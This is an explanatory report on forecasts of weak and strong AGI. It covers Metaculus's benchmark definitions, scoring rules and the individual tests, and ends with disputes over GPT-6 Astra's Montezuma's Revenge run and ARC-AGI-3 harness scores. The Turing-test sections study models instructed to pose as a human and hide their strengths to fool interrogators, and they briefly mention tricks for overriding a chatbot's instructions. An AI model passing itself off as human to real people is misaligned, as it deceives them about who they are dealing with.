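# From weak to strong AI: how long the step takes, and how accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

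## What weak and strong AI mean here, and how a milestone forecast is made and scored

Forecasters often divide artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one system that can handle many unrelated kinds of task, into a weak level and a strong level. The definitions used here come from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people put probabilities on future events. In January 2020, Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, defined the weak level by four tests. That August, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) defined the strong level by four harder ones. In an early copy of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a typical college-educated person could easily complete every test. The strong tests need only be possible for "at least some humans". Manifold's *When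 will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the strong list on a separate betting site. The two lists are called the weak and strong benchmarks here, or weak AGI and strong AGI for short.

The gap is the time from the weak benchmark to some stronger milestone. People ask about it because it is the time left to react once the weaker system exists. Laws, safety research and plans for lost jobs all take time, and a government that waits for the weak system before starting has only the gap to finish them. A few months would be too short for most legislation, while ten years would leave time to pass a law, discover that it works badly and replace it.

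A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* used the image of a fire alarm, and thought it had first rung inside the AI labs in 2017, or perhaps 2020. Another commenter expected an AI bubble and no AGI for at least ten years. The campaign group PauseAI cites the weak-AGI date in *Timelines to AGI* and worries that models with dangerous capabilities could be very close. The gap after weak AGI can be measured to a milestone other than the strong benchmark, so a forecast of its length is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone ends it. For example, Metaculus also has a question on the number of months from weak AGI to superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2026 its median answer was about 28 months.

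### The other "strong AI"

Philosophers used the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" first, but with different meanings. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the symbols against the rules and passes back other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so in Searle's view running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that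 the man is one part of a larger system and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

The forecasts do not depend on how that argument is resolved, because the Metaculus tests are about what a system can do, and Searle argued that performance cannot settle whether anything understands. A machine could pass all four strong tests without being strong AI in Searle's sense. Bergmann and Downie (2024) point out in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that the philosophical notion has no explicit standard of performance, so a conscious machine of unremarkable ability would qualify. They think the two ideas get mixed up because people usually take consciousness to be either a precondition of general intelligence or a result of it.

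"Weak AI" is also commonly used to mean narrow AI, such as a chess program, but this report does not use it that way. Metaculus's weak benchmark requires a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For instance, the system that plays the video game on the list should also be able to report on its progress in words.

### What a forecast question consists of

A Metaculus question has a title, some background and a set of resolution criteria. Resolving a question means ruling that it has an answer and stating the date or value that counts. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. Only they are binding, and they override the background where the two conflict.

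A forecast quoted by its title alone can mislead, because the title is less exact than the resolution conditions. The site therefore advises question writers to make the title match those conditions. The early copy of the weak question had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title with no qualifier, although its text described its four tests as arguably a lower bar than a rival definition. The current title uses "weakly general" instead.

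Some questions have yes-or-no answers. Others have a number or a date as the answer, so forecasters spread probability over a range. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them, or when one of its assumptions failed. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a group of questions about scores before September 2026, they annulled the question on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Ambiguous and annulled questions aren't scored, so they don't count toward anyone's track record.

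The weak benchmark's date is the first day somebody publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. If a lab passed all four tests without disclosing it, the date would not change.

The site combines users' answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It is not a market price, since nobody buys or sells anything. By default, the community prediction leaves out bots, which is starting to look like a significant omission. An AI won the site's seasonal tournament for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

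### Reading a median and its quartiles

Some time after mid-May 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the weak benchmark was 3 September 2027, with 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 in brackets behind it. The first date is the median: the crowd thought it as likely that the milestone would come before that day as after it. The dates in brackets are the quartiles. Together the three dates cut the forecast into four parts of equal probability:

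| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 23 September 2026 | 25% |
| 23 September 2026 to 3 September 2027 | 25% |
| 3 September 2027 to 1 November 2029 | 25% |
| After 1 November 2029 | 25% |

The second period lasts about eleven months and the third about twenty-six. Milestone forecasts are often skewed this way, because an event that has not happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected but can come much later. The last quarter has no end date. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), 2.3% of the probability lay after 2200.

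So "a 50% chance of weak AGI by September 2027" is a better summary than "Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2027". In that same 2025 copy, the lower quartile was 9 January 2026. The question was still open months after that date, but this does not count much against the forecast, because the crowd had put the chance of weak AGI arriving by then at only one in four.

Medians also change over time, so a quoted median is of little use without the date it was read. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for the same question was 23 June 2028, almost ten months later than the date above.

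### Early and late

In this report, a forecast is early if the predicted date was before the milestone came, or if the predicted score was higher than any system reached. It is late if the predicted date was after the milestone came, or if the predicted score was lower than the best system reached. These terms don't refer to when the forecast was made. They are less misleading than "optimistic" and "pessimistic", because many of the people who expect AI soonest are also the ones who fear it most.

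Take a date first. When a user of the betting site Manifold opened the market Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. At the end of that month the question was still open and the estimate had moved to 17 October 2027. The older median was therefore early, though nobody can say by how much until the question resolves. (One escape remains. Because the date of the public description counts, a later ruling could in principle settle on a system that somebody had described before 18 October 2025.)

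The comparison is cleaner with a benchmark score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's own publisher, the AI Futures Project, put the best actual score at 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The forecast was early because it predicted a gain of 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5. It would have been late if a model had scored 90%.

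### Scoring a forecast

Calling a forecast early or late gives only the direction of its error. Forecasters measure the size of the error with scoring rules, three of which come up often.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 30% to an event that happened scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

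The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score on a yes-or-no question is zero. For dates and quantities, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* replaces that probability with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
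|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

A forecaster who raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% and turns out to be wrong gets almost the same Brier score, but a log score that is 2.3 points worse. If the forecast turns out to be right, the increase improves the log score by only 0.009 points.

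The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to dates and quantities, and lower is again better. It treats a date forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("by the end of 2026?", "by the end of 2027?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2028 and 100% by the end of 2029, and the event happens in mid-2028. The four Brier scores are 0.0625, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0, which average about 0.09. The full CRPS does this at every point along the range instead of at four.

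All three rules are "proper", which means that forecasters score best on average by stating what they really believe. One plausible rule that isn't proper is to score forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question were whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% would average 0.72 under this rule, and one who exaggerates by answering 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

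Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, from its opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This matters little for most questions, but the weak-AGI question opened in 2020 and is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, the time before resolution would make up only about 4% of the average, and even an excellent forecaster would earn only a few points. The scoring therefore gives people little incentive to think hard about the question, though they may have other good reasons to do so.

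### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. When they forecast dates, the true date should fall between their first and third quartiles about half the time.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of a hundred questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the likely events from the unlikely ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives fifty of the questions 90% and the other fifty 10%, and is right nine times in ten in both groups. These forecasts are equally well calibrated but more useful, and they score 0.09. Date forecasts can have the same problem. A forecast with quartiles in 2030 and 2120 may be well calibrated but too wide to help someone decide what to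 do next year.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still get a mediocre score if the questions are hard. Metaculus staff calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. They suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, but the first weakly general AI system will arrive only once. That one outcome can show that a median was early or late, but not whether "25% by January 2026" was a reasonable forecast. The only test available is the same forecasters' record on other AI questions, which range from benchmark scores to export bans and lab funding. Metaculus warns that a good record across such a mixture does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

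## The weak and the strong benchmark, test by test

Anthony's question originally referred only to "AGI", but it had its present title by January 2023, when a futurist blog reposted it. The four tests stayed the same, so a 2020 Metaculus forecast of "AGI" was about the tests now used for weak AGI.

A forum post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, quotes both lists in full. Sorted by ability, they look like this:

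| Ability | Weak benchmark (question 3479) | Strong benchmark (question 5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Common sense | 90% on a robust Winograd-type test | None |
| Academic subjects | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
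| Video games | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | None |
| Programming | None | 90% of APPS interview problems at the first attempt |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari |

### The Loebner Silver test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a way to decide whether machines could be intelligent. He meant it to be very general, since the judge can ask about almost anything.

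The Loebner Prize was a competition built on this idea. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) reconstructs the rules of the 2018 final, which had four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human. A bot that fooled half the judges would have won the silver medal, but none ever did. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the competition, so no AI can win the medal now.

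It is unclear what "reliably" passing such a test would mean, because even a perfect imitation of a person would often fail it. If the judges can't tell the bot from the human, each has a 50% chance of picking the bot. The chance that at least two of the four pick it is 11/16, or about 69%.

The best evidence on modern systems comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each game an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which of the two was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned, which gave 1,023 usable games. The researchers delayed the AI's messages to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

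| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

A share of 50% would mean that interrogators were guessing. GPT-4.5 reached 73%, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. At that rate per judge, it would fool at least two out of four judges about 94% of the time.

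The persona was a written instruction to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. Without it, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games. Jones and Bergen still don't give the credit to whoever wrote the instruction. They point out that a developer could train a model to behave this way by default, and they think a model can pass in large part because its behaviour is so easy to change.

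A more serious limitation is that the interrogators were amateurs and mostly didn't try very hard to catch the machine. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the other side would react, or used standard tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Expert judges with 25 minutes would presumably do a lot more of this.

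Even so, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent of the Loebner test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That is fair if the criterion is read loosely, but the test is still open on a strict reading, because a five-minute conversation with a student is a much easier test than 25 minutes with an expert.

### The Winograd test

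A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can resolve. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A rule of thumb such as "choose the most recent noun" gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets only one right. A program that guesses scores 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

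The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easier to mark and harder to game. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs improved at it. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 the best system reached 72.5% on the original set of sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%. The November result came two months before the weak question opened, and may be why the criterion asks for a "robust version" and gives WinoGrande as its example.

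WinoGrande is a larger and harder set. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people originally scored 94% and the best model 79.1%. None of the later models it lists reached 90%.

Mollick's tally lists GPT-3 as having passed the Winograd test, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports scores of at most 89.7% on the original sentences and 77.7% on WinoGrande, both below the required 90%. GPT-4 also fell short in 2023, with 87.5%. Because it missed by only 2.5 points, a frontier model from late 2026 would very probably pass.

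Passing this test probably doesn't mean much. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. He and his co-authors, two of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that the sceptics were right and that solving the sentences is a poor measure of common sense.

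### The SAT test

The SAT is an exam for applicants to American universities. The system must take a full mathematics section from about 2015 to 2020 and score as well as the 75th percentile of that year's students. In 2016, that was 600 out of 800.

GPT-4 met this threshold when it came out in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists its score as 700, around the 89th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had narrowly missed the threshold with a score of 590.

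Two conditions complicate the result. The criterion allows the system "just images of the exam pages", whereas OpenAI supplied images only where a question needed them. This probably made little difference to the difficulty of the mathematics, but reading a page is part of the test. (With no images at all, GPT-4 still got 690.)

The second condition is that the training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are fine, evidently to stop a system from passing by memory. OpenAI did no special training for the exams it used and found that the model had seen a minority of their questions before. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. This precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many old SAT papers were in the training data, and OpenAI published no details of how it built the dataset. Any model trained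 on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten, so this condition, read literally, might rule out nearly every modern system.

The exam has also changed. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) reports that GPT-4 answered a higher share of questions correctly on later exams, and interprets this as the exam becoming easier. Comparing the system with students from the same year keeps its relative position fixed, but the mathematics it needs may differ between exams. GPT-4 passed by 100 points, so its pass doesn't depend on this difference.

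### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a long time without any sign that it is making progress. The benchmark therefore tests exploration and planning. The system gets only the picture on the screen and the normal controls, and must explore all 24 rooms.

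The time limit also tests how fast a system learns. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is about 21.6 million frames, while game-playing programs around 2020 often trained on billions.

However, the criterion has a loophole because it limits the hours spent on this game but not what the system learned beforehand. A developer could first train the system on very similar games, and a language model may have read descriptions of every room.

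In February 2026, Mollick counted this as the only weak test that AI had not yet passed. AI may have since passed it in a September 2026 run of the game.

### One system for everything

In Mollick's tally, three different models passed the first three tests, but the weak benchmark requires one unified system to pass them all. Metaculus also expects that system to be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd sentence. Similarly, Charles Ortiz, another early critic of the Winograd challenge, suggested in 2013 that a program should have to explain its choice of pronoun, so that it couldn't pass on tricks alone.

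The clause is weaker than it looks, because a narrow system could satisfy it. A developer could train a single neural network on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The network would have no separate parts and could talk about what it was doing, yet it might be poor at everything else. The clause is also explicitly not meant as a test of introspection, so the system's explanations need not accurately describe how it got its answers.

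The reply is that the tests differ so much that a system that passes them all will in practice be good at much else. This argument is more convincing now than in 2020, because developers have mostly built general models and then tried them on tests like these. It would still be wise to check how any system that passes was trained.

### The strong tests

The strong Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send pictures and audio files as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to do their best to unmask the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed.

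No system appears to have passed. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages in 4.2 minutes. At that pace, a two-hour conversation would have about 230 messages, and the AI would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout. It would also have to hide its strengths, because one of the best clues in the study that a witness was human was that they didn't know something. But interrogators who knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them than anyone else, so expert judges may be less of an obstacle than they sound.

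The criterion doesn't specify how many judges the AI has to fool. A later Metaculus question is stricter and clearer. It requires all the judges and human participants to be experts on AI and its weaknesses, and at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

The knowledge test uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, and later models have averaged above 90%, so the average is no longer a barrier. But a model must also score at least 75% in *every* subject, so a high average doesn't show that it has passed. A model that scored 95% in 50 subjects and 60% in the other seven would average 90.7% and still fail. A few errors in the answer key for one subject could also make a model fail.

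The strong benchmark requires a system to solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, with only one answer allowed for each. GPT-4 was far below this standard in 2023. On LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Coding is one of the areas where AI has improved most since then, and the best current models could very likely pass. Labs rarely report APPS scores any more, so this is an inference from their other results.

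For the robotics test, the system must control suitable hardware and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Again, one demonstration is enough. This test looks unmet, because no case of a robot building such a kit on its own has been widely reported. Question 5121 was still open when Longterm Wiki saved a copy in mid-March 2026, which suggests that at least one test was outstanding then.

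### Two lists, but not one scale

The weak and strong benchmarks both test conversation, and there the strong one is roughly a harder version of the weak one. Their other tests mostly measure different things. For example, only the weak benchmark includes a video game, and only the strong one involves moving a physical object. In principle, a system could meet the strong benchmark before meeting the weak one, which would make the gap negative.

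Robotics causes the biggest problem in interpreting the gap. Suppose that in 2027 one system passes every test on both lists except building the Ferrari, and five years later it gets a robot body good enough to build the car. The gap would be five years, but the system's ability to reason, write software and do research might have been far beyond human level for most of that time. In that case, a government that treated those five years as time to prepare would be badly mistaken. Robots could also mature early, leaving the two-hour Turing test as the last one passed.

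There is an old argument for including robotics anyway. Hugh Loebner (2001), the founder of the Loebner Prize, wrote in an email headed *Re: Turing Test question* that Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised, so he required the winning program to handle sound and images. He also wanted a robotics criterion but couldn't persuade the prize committee, and after the protests over sound and images he no longer had the strength to push for it. The strong benchmark includes robotics as well as sound and images. Whether it should include robotics depends on what the forecast is for. Robotics belongs in a forecast of when machines can do all human work, but it can mislead in a forecast of when AI becomes able to speed up its own development.

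### Which test is hardest, and is the strong list too weak?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in May 2023 that the Turing test was the hardest of the weak benchmark's four tests, because it was the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it, whereas the questions on a fixed exam don't change. The post added that an inexperienced judge could usually spot the chatbots of the time within two minutes. A bettor on Manifold instead named Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause as obstacles.

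Mollick's tally favours the bettor because it counts the Turing test as passed before the Atari game. But the tally relies on the loose reading of the Loebner criterion. If that criterion means 25 minutes with an expert, the post's argument still stands. Among the strong tests, only robotics and the two-hour conversation could plausibly be the hardest, now that current models are at or near the level the other two require.

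A commenter on the post argued that full automation of AI software research was a more important milestone to worry about, and that it would soon produce a system that could win the silver medal anyway. The reply was that full automation might be an even higher bar, since an AI posing as an ordinary person doesn't need to be a brilliant researcher. They were each right in a sense. Both benchmarks include passing for human, although this is neither necessary for dangerous or useful AI nor a good measure of it.

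Some people think even the strong list is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator finding it absurd to call the winning system AGI. The market had only seven traders using play money, so the number is weak evidence, but the objection is a good one, because a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass all four tests. The creator proposed asking instead whether anything fundamental, rather than a shortage of computing power or other resources, would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

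In the list's defence, two hours of hostile questioning can expose many kinds of rigidity, though it can't show whether a system would keep a company running for a year.

The same dispute arose over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles with no instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the score fell to 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The organisation behind the benchmark also said that a near-perfect score was not proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways that the real world is not.

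OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", without listing any tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports much less impressive results on tasks closer to that definition. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that involves automating whole workflows. A definition based on work is closer to what most people care about, but it would be much harder to say exactly when a system had met it.

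## When a demonstration counts as reaching a milestone

A forecast question needs more than a list of tests. It also needs a rule for deciding when somebody has shown that a system passes them. For the weak benchmark, Metaculus set out these steps:

1. Somebody demonstrates that a system passes all four tests, or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can.
2. If people dispute whether the system qualifies, a committee of three decides by majority vote. It consists of the question's author, Anthony, and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith.
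3. The official date is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities.

For the strong benchmark, Metaculus instead lists the demonstration, the developers' statement and the committee's vote as separate routes, and whichever comes first resolves the question. The committee can therefore vote without waiting for a dispute. Read literally, the rule could also let a credible statement from a lab settle the question before any robot had tried to assemble a model Ferrari.

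It is unclear how much a public description has to cover. Suppose the committee eventually decided that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had met the weak benchmark. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal version in early August 2026 and launched the model on 3 September, and somebody tried it on Montezuma's Revenge later that month. Any of these could be the official date. The earlier dates fit the wording better, because it refers to a system "subsequently judged" to qualify. Here the dates are a few weeks apart, but they could be years apart if nobody tested a system until long after its launch.

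### Why recognition can come late

The official date can fall well after a system first had the required abilities, partly because a lab may keep the system to itself. The internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics a month before the launch, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed the release to add safety tests. The public knew about the model in August only because OpenAI chose to publish the proofs.

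Another reason is that nobody may bother to run the tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for about 40 benchmarks, but none for WinoGrande, the SAT, a Turing test or an Atari game. Anthony chose these tests in 2020, and labs have little to gain from running them because customers are unlikely to ask about them. A Turing test with expert judges would also take some organising. The September run of Montezuma's Revenge came seven months after Ethan Mollick named the game as the only weak-AI test left.

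A lab could also satisfy the rule by simply stating that its model passes these four specific tests, but a lab that doesn't care about them has no reason to say so.

Finally, a run may break one of a benchmark's detailed rules. A system trained on eleven old SAT papers fails the weak benchmark as written, however good it is at mathematics. If a run doesn't count, the milestone isn't reached until a later run, perhaps by a later system, follows the rules.

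One past resolution suggests that Metaculus may not apply the fine print very strictly. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, and resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* lists two scores for o3: 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Only the second is above 85%, so the resolution must have relied on it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April was also different from the one tested. However, only four people had forecast on that question, so few had a reason to object, whereas about 1,800 have forecast on the weak benchmark.

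### Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. The setup often paused the game while the model thought, and the person who ran it doubted that the result met Metaculus's fine print. The conditions compare with the run as follows:

| Condition | The September run |
|---|---|
| The system learns the game | Astra had probably read guides to the game, but the criterion does not forbid this |
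| It uses only what is on the screen | Met if the harness sent nothing else |
| It uses the standard controls | Met if Astra could only make joystick moves, unless pausing counts as an extra control |
| It explores all 24 rooms | Not proved by reaching level 3 |
| It needs less than 100 hours of play | Very likely met if paused time doesn't count |
| The same system passes the other three tests | Not shown |

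The pauses are the most obvious problem. Much of the game's difficulty is in timing jumps over rolling skulls and across vanishing floors, and a person with a joystick can't pause to think. The criterion also belongs to a list of tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete, presumably under normal conditions.

There is a good case for allowing the pauses, though. The criterion is worded as the "equivalent" of less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that the limit applies to game time. In 2020, people expected the programs that passed to be ones that learned by trial and error in an emulator. The standard research emulator advances only when the program supplies its next move, so those programs also had unlimited time to choose it. It would be odd to allow this for them and forbid it for a language model. Because of the pauses, the run provides little evidence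 about whether Astra could act quickly in the physical world, but the weak benchmark doesn't test that.

The room count is a less obvious problem, but it is easier to settle because anyone with a full recording could check it. The criterion depends on how many rooms the player enters. Each level is a trip through the pyramid, so Astra must have reached the end twice, but a player can finish a level without entering every room.

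The condition about the screen could matter more. Harnesses for games often pass the model extra information, and an Atari run with such help would not meet the condition. For example, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a different run in which the harness supplied the character's position along with screenshots.

Even a flawless run would have satisfied only one of the four tests. Astra would very probably pass the SAT and Winograd tests if nobody enforced the limit on old SAT papers. The Turing test result is harder to predict because it depends on how strictly one interprets the Loebner criterion. The unified-system clause should not be much of an obstacle, since Astra is a single model that can clearly talk about what it is doing.

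Metaculus does not appear to have resolved question 3479. Nobody had reported a ruling by early December 2026, so there is no official resolution date or reasoning to examine. A Metaculus listing archived in late October still showed the question as open, but its forecasts matched those in a copy from July. The listing may therefore predate Astra, so we can't use it to judge how forecasters reacted to the run.

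### One model, two scores

The dispute over pausing is about the harness, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a better-documented case of how much a harness can matter. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number a typical person took, rather than measuring the share of games solved. A model scores 100% if it is at least as efficient as that person on every level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

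ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. ARC Prize is the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move the model loses its private reasoning, and it carries forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it also uses "compaction", which means summarising the older material. Astra's scores and costs depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

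| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

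The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because there the model had to work out much of the game again at every move. The memory also made the runs cheaper at every level of reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for this kind of setup in July. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was doing so badly, and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI considers this the fair test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings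 in its products.

ARC Prize originally worried that a score could reflect the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, published in July by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games with a different harness. It had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. The models themselves were not changed.

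François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are open to every paying user, provided that the settings and the cost are clearly reported. By that standard, OpenAI's two settings are acceptable and the harness by Zeng and colleagues is not. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels, but it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

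Chollet's line seems right. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, while the 99.9% score is better for judging what people can do with Astra, since nobody using it for real work would wipe its memory after every step. The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, though. Under ARC Prize's own setup, better models raised the best score on its non-public games from 0.5% in March to 30.2% by the end of July (by Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September.

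In September, a question asking when AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could not have been resolved cleanly if it didn't name a harness. The weak benchmark has the same problem, because its author wrote it before language models needed harnesses to play games.

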